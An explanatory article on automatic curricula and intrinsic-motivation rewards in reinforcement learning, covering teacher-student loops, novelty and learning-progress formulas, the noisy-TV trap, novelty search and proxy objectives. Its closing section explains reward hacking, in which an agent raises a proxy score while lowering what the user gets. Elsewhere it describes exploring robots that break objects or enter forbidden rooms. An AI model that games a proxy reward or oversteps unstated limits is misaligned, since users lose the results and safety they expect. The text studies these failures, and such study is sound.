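# Automatic curricula and the user's goals: when an agent's self-set exploration objectives only approximate what is wanted

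## What is an automatic curriculum, and when does it serve its user?

An automatic curriculum is a procedure that chooses or creates a learning system's training tasks while the system learns, without a person putting them in order. *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, describes a family of mechanisms that fit the choice of learning situations to what the learner can currently do. The survey traces the older idea of training machines on easy cases before hard ones to a 1985 experiment in which a controller learned to balance a pole on a cart, with researchers choosing to start with long, light poles and move on to shorter, heavier ones.

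Automatic methods let software order the tasks, partly because writing tasks by hand is slow and expensive. *CuES* (2025), a framework for training language-model agents, addresses the case where developers have an interactive environment, such as a simulated web shop, but no training tasks. The agent has to produce its own.

This description leaves out the user, the person or organisation that the finished system should serve. An automatic curriculum can serve that user very well or hardly at all, and we need some terms to distinguish the two cases.

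### Rewards, policies and tasks

Most of the research belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards from one attempt, called an episode. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) defines a task as the combination of states, actions, rules by which actions change states, and reward function, so changing any one of these makes a different task.

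The reward can come from two sources. Task reward (also called extrinsic reward) represents what the user wants, for instance one point for each parcel delivered. Intrinsic reward is calculated from the agent's own experience, for instance as a bonus for reaching a state it has rarely seen, and the formula doesn't refer to the user's task. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, trace the term "intrinsic" to psychology's distinction between doing something for a specific rewarding outcome and doing it because it is enjoyable in itself.

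### The loop of teacher and student

Many automatic curricula use the same basic loop. A teacher proposes a task, a student attempts it, a verifier scores the attempt, and the score updates both teacher and student. The teacher, student and verifier may be separate programs or roles of one model.

*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple automatic curriculum in which a teacher algorithm chooses the student's tasks using only the student's scores. The teacher's reward is the change in the student's score on a task since the teacher last set it. If the score rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the teacher receives a reward of 0.3 and becomes more likely to choose that task again. Once the student has mastered the task, the score stops changing, the reward falls to zero, and the teacher shifts to other tasks. To counter forgetting, the teacher uses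 the absolute value of the change, so a falling score also makes it more likely to choose a task.

Matiisen and colleagues wanted success on one final task, but they rewarded the teacher for progress on every task, because a beginner scores zero on the final task and a run of zeros gives the teacher no information. They state that this substitution assumes the final task contains the elements of the earlier ones, so that skill on those usually carries over. The assumption held in their test, a set of five mazes in the video game Minecraft with rooms separated by walls and lava. An agent that trained only on the last maze made no progress, while the automatic curriculum did about as well as one that the researchers had tuned by hand. But people had picked the five mazes with the last one in mind. Matiisen and colleagues wrote that when a system invents its own subtasks, the method is "not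 guaranteed to help in learning the final task".

Systems also differ in what the curriculum controls. Some choose goals inside a fixed environment, such as where a robot arm should move a block. Others choose the environment itself, generating harder mazes or rougher ground as the agent improves. Still others leave both goals and environment alone and reward the agent for reaching novel states. Portelas and colleagues explain that this also produces a curriculum, because states lose their novelty once the agent has explored them and the reward shifts to less familiar ones.

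An autotelic agent, from the Greek for "self" and "end", generates its own goals and learns to achieve them, whereas an agent that collects novelty bonuses need not represent any goal. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal as a compact representation paired with an achievement function that measures progress towards the goal. For the goal "red block on the shelf", the representation might be a numerical encoding of that phrase, and the achievement function checks whether the block is there. An agent that generates its own goals needs both parts to work, and an error in the achievement function can go unnoticed for a long time because the agent's own score will look fine.

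### Marking the learner after free practice

How should anyone grade a learner that sets its own tasks? Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, split its life into two phases. In the "intrinsic phase" the robot explores freely, with no assigned task. In the "extrinsic phase" it faces tasks drawn at random from those that a user might choose in the same environment. The aim of the free phase is to find the controller settings θ that give the best average result in the later one:

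θ* = arg max_θ E_{g∼τ(g)} [ E_{π(a|s,g,θ)} R(g) ]

Here g is a goal, τ(g) is the distribution of goals, π is the policy that picks action a in state s while pursuing g, R(g) is the total reward that measures performance on g, and E is an average. One could estimate the quantity by drawing many goals from τ, letting the robot attempt each one several times, and averaging the rewards.

The expression does not include the robot's practice history. A robot that practiced the user's tasks for a month and one that stacked pebbles get the same score if they then perform the user's tasks equally well. Goal fidelity is a descriptive label for how well training on self-set tasks serves the target tasks and respects the user's limits. It therefore depends primarily on results on the target tasks, by which the user will judge the system, and a resemblance between practice and target tasks is at most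 a clue to those results.

Much then depends on τ. Baldassarre and colleagues let it cover every goal possible in the environment. That does little harm in a bare laboratory scene, where there is little to learn and the robot will probably have come across whatever the user requests. A real house offers endless possible goals, and the robot doesn't have time to learn them all. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, define an objective that can be better fitted to a particular user. It multiplies the learner's performance on each task m at the end of training by a weight w(m), then adds up the products. Someone who cares about only five tasks can put all the weight on those five. But as Portelas and colleagues observe, working methods usually optimise an easier surrogate, such as learning progress (the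 recent change in competence on a task) or the diversity of what the agent has tried. In their basic forms, these surrogates don't include the weights w(m).

### A hundred tasks and a budget

To put numbers on the trade-offs, suppose an environment offers 100 learnable tasks, each of which takes 10 episodes to learn. The agent has a budget of 500 episodes. The user will ask for 5 of the tasks, but the curriculum has no information about which.

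A learner that takes the 100 tasks in random order, finishing each before it starts the next, learns 50 of them in 500 episodes. Each task has a one-in-two chance of being learned, so on average the learner can do 2.5 of the user's 5. Spreading the episodes evenly would be worse, because each task would get five episodes and needs ten. A learner that knew the user's list could learn those 5 tasks in 50 episodes and leave 450 unused. So far in this example, one task is a better choice than another only if it is on the user's list and the other is not.

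Now suppose each of the user's 5 tasks requires two preparatory tasks, ten in all, which come from the same 100 and which the user will never request. A learner that practises only the user's 5 learns none of them, even with all 500 episodes. A learner that covers tasks in random order learns 0.2 of the 5 on average, because each requested task has only about a 4% chance of being among the 50 covered and coming after both of its preparatory tasks. A faithful curriculum uses 100 episodes on the preparatory tasks and 50 on the requested ones, and learns all 5. Two thirds of its practice goes to tasks the user never requests, so someone who read only the training logs would rank it below the target-only learner for relevance.

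Such preparatory tasks, which researchers call stepping stones, make the teacher's job difficult. Pappalardo and colleagues give three conditions under which it is optimal to choose the task that promises the most immediate progress on itself: all tasks matter equally, practice on one task has no immediate effect on the others, and practice does not change how much later practice can teach. The first version of the example breaks only the first condition, and a teacher that knows the weights can correct for this by multiplying each task's expected progress by its weight, w(m). This correction fails for stepping stones because their own weight is zero and they are valuable only for what they make learnable afterwards.

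A teacher cannot detect such dependencies early on from scores alone. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) describes two tasks, A and B, where the student cannot start learning B until it has made some progress on A. At the start it scores zero on both, so its learning progress is also zero on both, and a teacher that follows learning progress samples them equally. The student therefore spends half its early practice on B, which it cannot yet learn, and the waste grows with the number of tasks.

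Pappalardo and colleagues found the same pattern in Craftax, a game in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures. They wrote 256 goals and made four of them the target in turn: reaching the dungeon, defeating a skeleton, holding 64 pieces of wood and placing a furnace. Agents that spent the whole training budget on the target finished with zero success on all four. One curriculum used a language model to estimate which goals prepare an agent for others and when a goal was ready to practise. Its success rates were 44% on the dungeon, 17% on the wood and 79% on the furnace. A curriculum that followed learning progress on the target without those estimates reached 2%, 0% and 0%. The two were about level on the skeleton. Each figure is a mean over only five runs, and the runs varied a good deal, but the failure of target-only practice looks clear.

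How to interpret such results also depends on whether training time includes the time spent on earlier tasks. Narvekar and colleagues distinguish "weak transfer", which excludes that time, from "strong transfer", which includes it. The 500-episode budget above includes it, so it measures strong transfer.

The experiment in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) follows the two-phase design closely and uses the weak accounting. Thirteen language-model agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, spent thirty hours on a simulated island. They were told they were curious and given no task. They learned by writing notes to files, and the model's weights never changed. Each agent then spent one hour on each of four set goals, as did otherwise identical agents with empty notes. When the goal was to get objects onto the island's highest point, the experienced agents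 averaged 10.3 and the newcomers 3.5. For building the tallest tower, the two groups scored about the same, and two experienced agents managed only four blocks, fewer than any newcomer. Free practice was generally better than none, but no group spent thirty hours practising the four goals themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how free practice compares with that.

### Where practice parts from the user

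An automatic curriculum can drift from the user's goals when the teacher sets tasks that are neither on the user's list nor preparation for anything on it. Baldassarre and colleagues expect this to happen to robots in unstructured environments, where almost any action has a surprising effect to investigate and robots can use up their learning time in one small part of their surroundings.

An automatic curriculum can also go wrong in how it judges success. Even if the tasks are perfectly chosen, a verifier that accepts failures will train the student to repeat them. One of the agents on the island claimed a record of fifty juggling cycles, then checked the timings and found that it had recaptured the cube each time before the cube had flown. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Another agent did not catch its mistake. It had wrongly noted that placing blocks was an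 unreliable way to stack them, and its score on the tallest tower rose when Cloos and colleagues deleted the note.

An exploration reward can also keep influencing an agent after it has stopped being useful. Designers often add an intrinsic reward to the task reward so that the agent will search more widely, and training then improves the sum of the two. The policy with the highest sum may not deliver the most parcels, because it may keep making detours through unfamiliar streets after it has learned the route. The user can therefore get a worse courier even when the tasks are relevant and scored correctly.

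Serving the user also requires respecting limits the user has not stated. Baldassarre and colleagues describe a robot that searches a personal bag, breaks fragile objects while handling them or enters a forbidden room, and they propose giving the robot an internal representation of what its users want. The two-phase formula does not measure such harm by itself, because it averages performance on the goals of the second phase. A robot that smashed a shelf of glasses while learning to wash up can still get a full score for washing up. Adding more target tasks would not help much, because people rarely think to list "leave my bag alone" as a task.

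## What do novelty, learning progress and difficulty pay an agent to do?

An intrinsic reward is a formula, and training pushes an agent towards whatever behaviour makes the result large. Designers pick a formula because they expect a large result to go with useful practice. Sometimes the behaviour that produces the largest result isn't useful practice, and designers can often predict this from the formula before training.

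Colas and colleagues sort intrinsic rewards into two families. Knowledge-based rewards compare what the agent experiences with what it already knew or expected. Competence-based rewards depend on how well the agent achieves goals it sets itself. Novelty, prediction error and information gain are knowledge-based. Learning progress can be either, since an agent can get better at predicting or at achieving its goals.

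### Six formulas

In the formulas below, r is the intrinsic reward, s is the current state, a is the agent's action and s′ is the next state.

Count-based novelty pays for the unfamiliar:

r = 1/√N(s,a)

A count-based novelty bonus gives an agent a reward of 1/√N(s,a), where N(s,a) is the number of times it has tried action a in state s, including the present try. The first try earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1, so the agent earns most by choosing whatever it has tried least. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) also gives a steeper version, 1/N. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so for images designers replace the count with a "pseudo-count", calculated from a model's estimate of how familiar an image is.

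Prediction error pays for surprise:

r = ‖f(s,a) − s′‖

Here f is a model that the agent trains as it acts to predict the next state, and the bars stand for the distance between the prediction and the outcome. If the model gives probabilities, designers can instead use r = −log₂ q(s′), where q(s′) is the probability the model gave to the state that followed. Both rewards are highest where the model predicts worst. With the second, the reward is 1 bit for an outcome the model gave a probability of 1/2, and 4 bits for one it gave a probability of 1/16.

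Information gain pays for a reduction in uncertainty about how the world works:

r = H(beliefs before seeing s′) − H(beliefs after seeing s′)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose a button always lights the same one of four lamps, and the agent considers each lamp equally likely, so its uncertainty is 2 bits. The agent gets a reward of 2 bits for the first press, which reveals the lamp, and nothing for later presses. It gets no reward for tossing a coin it already knows to be fair, even on the first toss.

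Empowerment pays for influence:

r = max I(a; s′ | s)

I is mutual information, here the number of bits by which knowing the agent's action would reduce uncertainty about the next state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. Empowerment is 2 bits in front of four buttons that each light a different lamp, and zero in a cell where every action has the same result. Caron and colleagues say this reward nudges agents towards more controllable states. The reward doesn't require learning, because an agent that already understands the four buttons perfectly still receives 2 bits a step for staying near them.

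Learning progress pays for improvement:

r = p(now) − p(before)

Here p is the agent's success rate on a task in each of two successive periods of practice. For an agent that learns to predict, the equivalent measure is its earlier error minus its present error.

Intermediate difficulty pays for tasks that the agent sometimes manages and sometimes doesn't:

r = p(1 − p)

If p is the agent's success rate on a task, p(1 − p) is zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and peaks at 0.25 when it succeeds half the time. If the agent tries a task twice, the chance that one try succeeds and the other fails is 2p(1 − p), so the formula favours tasks on which the agent has both successes and failures to compare. Some teachers instead use regret, which is how far a policy's return in a situation falls short of the best possible return there. The idea of a best level of challenge is older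 than any of these algorithms. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) traces it to the psychologists Berlyne, who thought that an intermediate level of novelty was the most rewarding, and Csikszentmihalyi, who studied activities that demand slightly more skill than a person has.

The survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* defines an activity as intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing information from different stimuli, "independently of their semantics". An agent therefore gets the same reward for finding a new regularity in wallpaper as for finding an equally large one in a patient's heartbeat.

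### Why a screen of random noise captures an agent

An agent in a maze might be rewarded for its prediction error. One wall of the maze has a screen that switches at random to one of sixteen patterns at every step. At first the agent's model predicts badly everywhere, so the agent earns reward wherever it goes.

As the model improves, an agent that earned 8 bits of reward on its first visit to a corridor might earn 4 on the second and 2 on the third. If the reward keeps halving, the total from that corridor will never exceed 16 bits, however often the agent returns.

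The model also improves at predicting the screen, learning that there are sixteen patterns, all equally likely. After that it has nothing more to learn, but it still assigns the next pattern a probability of only 1/16, so the agent keeps getting 4 bits of reward per step. In five steps in front of the screen, the agent gets 20 bits, more than it can get from the corridor in its lifetime. The agent stays there because its policy learns only from reward, and facing the screen now brings more reward than anything else in the maze.

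Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, explain it through the value that the reward approaches in the long run. On average, the surprise at any place is the sum of two amounts:

average surprise = entropy of the outcome + gap between the model and the truth

A prediction-error reward mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the gap between the agent's model and the world, which experience can shrink to zero. The rest is aleatoric uncertainty, the entropy of the world itself, which remains however much the agent learns.

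The trap doesn't require true randomness. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a robot that runs fast into a wall because it can't predict how it will bounce. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but predicting it would take perfect knowledge of the robot's body and the wall. The bounce is therefore as unpredictable to the robot as a noisy screen, and hitting the wall may also damage the robot.

Counting visits only partly stops an agent from seeking out random noise. If the noise has just sixteen possible patterns, the count for each one grows and the novelty bonus shrinks. But an agent watching a million flickering pixels almost never sees the same picture twice, so nearly every picture counts as new.

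Another defence is to hide the noise from the model, for instance by having it predict only features of the scene that help identify the agent's action, which excludes random flicker. But Jarrett and colleagues point out that this can fail when the agent's own actions produce the noise, as they would if it held the remote control. Their method gives the model a summary of the unpredictable part of each outcome after the event, and rewards the agent only for the error that remains. They compare it to a bet on a die. Someone who understands the game can't predict a loss but can explain it fully once they see the roll, so curiosity gives them no reason to keep betting. The method improved exploration in difficult Atari games with some randomness in the controls.

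### Paying for improvement instead of error

The older remedy is to reward learning progress. Jürgen Schmidhuber had first proposed rewarding a controller whenever its model's predictions were wrong. He expected the reward to fade as the model improved, so that the controller would get "bored" and move on. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), he identified the flaw in this proposal. Where outcomes involve chance, the controller will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable and collect reward even though its model can't be expected to improve.

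His solution was to reward the change in how reliable the predictions are. A second module learns to estimate the size of the model's error in each situation, and the controller's reward is the change in that estimate after each new observation. In the maze, the corridor's error falls from 8 bits to 4 between two visits, so the agent receives a reward of 4. At the screen, the error stays at 4 bits, so it receives none.

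Schmidhuber tested the idea in an artificial environment with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others fixed. The curious system's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than that of a system that explored at random. The comparison was only with random search, so it doesn't show how much better the new reward was than the old one. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) gives a simpler example, in which red boxes each contain a new pattern that is easy to learn and blue boxes contain white noise. An agent rewarded for learning progress needs only one rule, to open the next red box.

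Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, adapted learning progress for robots that can do many different things. Their first formula was

LP(t) = −(E(t) − E(t − 150))

where E(t) is the average prediction error over the last 150 steps. This has a loophole. Suppose a robot bumps into walls at random and its average error is 0.8. Then it stops and looks at the wall, which is easy to predict, and its error drops to 0.1. The formula records progress of 0.7, although the robot has learned nothing. By alternating between bumping and stopping, it can earn this false progress again and again.

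To close the loophole, Oudeyer and Kaplan compared errors only between similar situations. Their software divides the robot's experience into regions, each with its own predictor and error record, and splits a region in two once it holds more than 250 examples. A robot facing a wall is then credited with progress only if it predicts that view better than it did before. Schmidhuber addresses the same problem by testing the old and new models on the same data.

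Oudeyer and Kaplan tried their method on a simulated two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy that reacts to sounds. The robot had to learn to predict its distance from the toy. When the robot makes a low sound, the toy moves at random. A middle-range sound makes the toy stop, and the distance then depends on the robot's wheel speeds. A high sound makes the toy jump to the robot, so the distance is always close to zero. The robot concentrated on high sounds first, because they were easy and brought quick progress. When that progress ran out, it turned to the middle range. It spent little time on low sounds throughout.

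So an agent rewarded for learning progress can learn easy lessons before hard ones and skip the impossible ones without human help. But the robot learned about the toy because its designers had made distance to the toy the only thing it had to predict. In a setting with many things to learn, somebody or something has to choose what the agent learns about.

### Four tasks, two formulas

Suppose a teacher has to choose among four tasks, and the user needs only the last of them.

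| Task | Success rate, before and now | Learning progress | p(1 − p) now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A task the agent has mastered | 1, then 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A learnable task the user does not need | 0.4, then 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Guessing the toss of a fair coin | 0.5, then 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The user's hard task | 0, then 0 | 0 | 0 |

A score based on intermediate difficulty is the same for the coin and the learnable task, because the agent's success rate is one half whether it is halfway to mastery or just guessing. A teacher that allocates practice in proportion to p(1 − p) would therefore give half of it to the coin. Once the agent has mastered the learnable task, p(1 − p) for that task falls to zero and the coin is the only task left with a positive score. The agent then practices only coin guessing, much as the prediction-error agent keeps watching its screen.

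Rewarding learning progress steers the agent away from the coin, but it also sends all the practice to the task the user doesn't need and scores the user's task the same as the mastered one. Oudeyer and Kaplan's robot took a random action one time in ten to discover new sources of progress. A teacher that picked tasks at random that often would spend one fortieth of the practice on the user's task, and those attempts would probably fail if the task requires a skill the agent hasn't learned yet.

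Multiplying progress by the weights w(m) doesn't help here, even if the teacher knows them exactly. The learnable task has a weight of 0 and the user's task has progress of 0, so both products are zero until the agent's success rate on the user's task changes. The learnable task might also be a stepping stone to the user's task, in which case a teacher that follows learning progress would be right to choose it. The table can't show whether it is, because the numbers would be the same either way.

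The coin's learning progress is zero only when measured with its true success rates, and a real teacher has to estimate those from a limited number of attempts. If the agent makes 20 guesses in each period, chance alone will make the two measured rates differ by about 0.13 on average, which is more than the real progress of 0.1 on the learnable task. Matiisen and colleagues' teacher uses the absolute value of the change, so lucky and unlucky differences would not cancel out, and the coin would look like a promising task. With 200 guesses in each period, the average difference falls to about 0.04. Longer records reduce this noise but make the teacher slower to detect real progress.

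This may be part of why noise is still a research problem more than thirty years after Schmidhuber's paper. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a new reward based on learning progress, partly because of evidence from neuroscience that people monitor their progress when they explore. It argues that such a reward is naturally robust because an agent makes no progress on an unlearnable event, but it describes robust exploration near noisy screens as an open problem.

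### The alarm environment

Of the six formulas, information gain looks the safest against noise. Caron and colleagues prove that rewards of this kind shrink to zero once the agent is certain enough about how its environment works. These rewards are hard to calculate, because an agent with a large neural network can only approximate its own uncertainty. One method trains several models and measures how much they disagree, but Jarrett and colleagues note that the models often settle on the same outputs too early.

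In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (October 2026), Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett assume that an agent can compute the exact best policy for each reward, however difficult that is. They ask what that policy would do and whether it would gather the most informative experience available.

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup the agent chooses one of two modes and can't switch later. In inspection mode the machine immediately reports whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display stays off for good. In play mode the display stays on and responds to button presses with digits and colours, but the agent gets no report. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, which includes a random element like a coin toss, so it can't learn anything from watching it. In both modes the agent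 observes the alarm if it rings.

Viteri and colleagues compare the two modes by asking whether an agent could use its record of one to imitate a record of the other. The imitation has to match the probabilities of the real record, whichever possible world is the true one. An inspecting agent can do this easily, by copying the alarm signals it observed and tossing coins to make up the display. A playing agent can't imitate the startup report. After any finite period of silence the alarm might still ring, or it might never ring, and the agent's record looks the same in both cases. The best it can do is guess. If a policy inspects with probability s, its worst-case error in imitating the report is

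(1 − s)/2

which is 0 for an agent that always inspects and 1/2 for an agent that never does. Inspection is therefore strictly more informative. Several standard rewards nevertheless have best policies that play.

| Reward | Best policy | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | Play | Any finite period of at least 64 steps. Over an unlimited period all policies tie |
| Prediction reward (two versions) | Play | Any discounting of later rewards |
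| Empowerment | Play | Any discounting, or the long-run average |
| Information gain and Brier gain | Inspect | Any finite period or any discounting. All policies tie in the undiscounted, unlimited total |
| Hellinger and Absolute belief change | Inspect | Any discounting, and also the undiscounted total. Both fail in a separate example |

Discounting multiplies each reward by a factor below one for every step of delay, so earlier rewards count for more. Brier gain, Hellinger and Absolute are three measures of how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs.

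The count bonus fails because a display that is off always gives the same reading, which soon stops being novel, while a live display keeps giving several different ones. Viteri and colleagues' bounds imply that over 1,000 steps an inspecting agent can earn at most about 65, while an agent that keeps pressing one of the play buttons earns at least 85. Prediction rewards fail as they do with the noisy screen, because the coin toss in the display is surprising every time. Empowerment fails because the agent has one bit of control at each display step when the display is live and none when it is off.

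An agent rewarded for information gain chooses to inspect as long as time matters. If it doesn't, every policy earns the same total of 2 bits. The playing agent will hear the alarm if it rings, and the longer the silence lasts, the less likely a later ring becomes, so on average its uncertainty also shrinks to nothing. The inspecting agent gets its information sooner, but that doesn't change an undiscounted total over unlimited time. The tie requires infinitely many possible delays. Viteri and colleagues prove that with finitely many possible worlds, each with nonzero initial probability, the undiscounted totals of information gain and Brier gain reward every strict improvement in exploration.

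The separate example in the last row of the table involves four unknown bits, which give sixteen equally likely possibilities. One option reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three, one at a time, and never the fourth. The Absolute reward adds up the sizes of the changes in probability over all sixteen possibilities. Revealing everything at once raises one probability by 15/16 and lowers the other fifteen by 1/16 each, for a reward of 1.875. Revealing a single bit eliminates half of the remaining possibilities and doubles the probability of the rest, for a reward of 1, so three such steps give 3. An agent can therefore get a larger reward for learning less if it learns in small steps. Information gain gives 4 bits for the full answer and 3 for the partial one.

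Viteri and colleagues found similar failures in other small environments with rewards that favour varied states, varied actions or distinct skills. They did not test learning progress measured as a change in success rate. The closest reward they studied is compression progress, which rewards an agent when an improved model gives a shorter description of the agent's stored experience. In a two-button example, designers who fix the compression method before deciding which button is informative can always wire the machine so that one of the best policies presses the wrong button. They leave open what happens when the compression method takes the set of possible worlds into account.

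Viteri and colleagues derived all the alarm results mathematically for exactly optimal policies and trained no agents. A trained agent might never find the best policy for its reward, and an agent with a count bonus might inspect by accident during training. The environment is an extreme case, because the decisive choice comes first and is irreversible. If the machine let the agent switch modes, an agent that played first could still inspect later. Still, the proofs show that these rewards can fail even when an agent maximises them perfectly. Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rises with every strict improvement in exploration, but no general algorithm can calculate it.

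### From information to the user's tasks

Self-directed practice serves the user only if the intrinsic reward leads to informative exploration and that exploration leads to competence at the user's tasks. The first condition fails with the noisy screen, the coin and the alarm's display, where the agent earns reward without learning anything about the world. The second fails with the learnable task that the user doesn't need, where the agent learns something that doesn't help the user. Only experiments can show how often these failures happen with trained agents, by checking whether intrinsic reward rises and falls with success at the user's tasks.

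Fixing the first link does not fix the second. Suppose the alarm machine's user wants the agent to show a particular digit on the display whenever they ask. Inspection is the better choice by Viteri and colleagues' standard, which depends only on what the agent's records could reproduce and doesn't require the agent to keep control of anything. But inspection switches the display off permanently. An agent that explored perfectly by this standard would make the user's task impossible with its first action, while an agent that played with the display could still do what the user asked.

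## Why not train on the user's goal directly, and what does a substitute cost?

Exploration rewards can take an agent far from the user's task, but rewarding only the task can fail when the task is hard, because an untrained agent never succeeds and so never earns a reward. This happened to the Craftax agents that practised only their target task. Designers often respond by rewarding partial progress, for instance with a point for every metre the agent moves closer to an exit. Such scores can mislead the agent, and this is the first argument for exploring without a goal.

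### A maze where getting closer doesn't help

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) calls a problem deceptive if a search that follows the score is unlikely to reach the objective in a reasonable time. Its everyday example is a finger trap, a woven tube that grips your fingers harder when you pull them apart. To escape, you first have to push your fingers together, which looks like a step backwards.

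They tested the idea by evolving small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. Their software kept a population of 250 networks, tested each one, and made altered copies of those with the best scores. In one version the score was the robot's closeness to the exit, in a straight line, at the end of its run. In another, called novelty search, the score was

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

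where x is the place where the robot stopped, μᵢ is the i-th nearest stopping place of other robots, past or present, and k was 15. A robot that stops in a crowded corner scores close to zero, and one that stops in an empty corridor scores well, wherever the exit is. A third version selected networks at random.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
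| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

In the hard maze, dead ends lead towards the exit, and a robot has to move well away from the exit before it can get there. Scoring robots on their closeness to the exit worked no better than chance. Even in the medium maze, novelty search needed only about a third as many trials as scoring on closeness did. Novelty search also did better on a harder problem, teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Over 50 runs, its robots walked 4.0 metres on average in 15 seconds, against 2.9 metres for robots scored on distance walked.

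The user wants the robot at the exit, and straight-line closeness is only a stand-in that ignores the walls, so these results don't show that the user's goal was the wrong thing to reward. Distance along the corridors would have been a much better guide, but a designer can calculate it only by working out the route first. Rewarding the goal itself, with one point for reaching the exit and zero otherwise, would probably have done about as well as random selection, because every robot scores zero until the first success, and the search stops there.

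Novelty search also depends on its designers' choices. Lehman and Stanley measured novelty by where the robot stopped, which is what matters for reaching an exit. When they instead measured it by distance from the exit, so that two robots equally far away on opposite sides counted as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Removing the maze's outer walls did more damage, cutting success to 5%, because a robot could keep earning novelty by stopping somewhere new in the empty space outside.

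Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than searching for an objective. Novelty search doesn't tend to refine a solution once it finds one, so they suggest using it to find a rough solution and then using an objective to refine that solution.

### Can anyone recognise a stepping stone in advance?

They argue more broadly that the intermediate steps, or stepping stones, to a difficult goal often don't resemble the goal, so a score based on resemblance discards them. A designer who knew the right steps could reward them by hand, but Lehman and Stanley think identifying them "may be difficult or impossible" for ambitious goals. They therefore propose rewarding anything new and using it as a starting point for further search. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they add that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps in choosing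 a direction for the search.

The maze experiment supports only part of this argument. It shows that a plausible score can mislead, but not that nobody could have chosen a better one, since anyone looking at the maze from above can see which corridor to reward. In Craftax, a language model's estimates of which goals prepare an agent for others helped a great deal. The argument is more convincing for goals nobody has reached, because there is no experience to draw on. Even then, novelty search rewards everything new along with the stepping stones, and the amount of wasted exploration depends on how many other new things there are to find.

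Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make a stronger claim. They are researchers at Google DeepMind, and they argue that any AI able to outperform all humans at a wide range of tasks must be open-ended. By this they mean that an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. If ℓ(t,T) is the observer's error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products, the two conditions are:

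- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with a larger expected error, ℓ(t,T′) > ℓ(t,T).
- Learnability: seeing more products before T always reduces the expected error on T.

A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels is novel but not learnable, since the earlier channels don't help anyone predict the next one.

They argue that people accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, and that training on ever larger collections of existing text is unlikely to reproduce this. A superhuman system would have to create and test its own knowledge and learn to choose its training data. If they are right, the most ambitious uses of AI will require self-directed practice.

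The reward can still include the user's goal. AlphaGo, one of their main examples of an open-ended system, improved at the board game Go by playing against itself, with winning as the aim throughout, and human experts kept finding its play surprising and instructive. Their other main example, the agent AdA, chose its practice from 25 billion variations of simulated tasks, and its novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

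In Hughes and colleagues' definition, human interests enter through the observer, whose measure of error determines which features of a product count. They want the observer to be human and the search to aim at knowledge that people can understand and benefit from. This narrows the search, but an observer's curiosity can still differ from a user's needs. For example, a stream of increasingly strange aircraft designs might fascinate an engineering student for years without including one that an airline would buy.

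### When two scores rank behaviour differently

Novelty and closeness to the exit are both proxy objectives, measurable quantities that a designer optimises in place of what the user wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising a proxy could make things worse. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

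J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, a switch from one policy to the other can raise the proxy and lower what the user gets.

Their example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen is easy to adapt to novelty bonuses. Suppose the user values the three rooms equally, while the robot receives a bonus of 1/√N for its Nth visit to a room. The next visit would be the first to the attic and the 25th to each of the other rooms, so the bonuses are 1, 0.2 and 0.2. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 and cleaning both other rooms earns 0.4, but the user prefers two clean rooms to one, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. Once the attic is also due for its 25th visit, all three bonuses are 0.2 and the robot's ranking matches the user's. The match is a coincidence, and it ends when the robot discovers a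 shed that the user doesn't care about.

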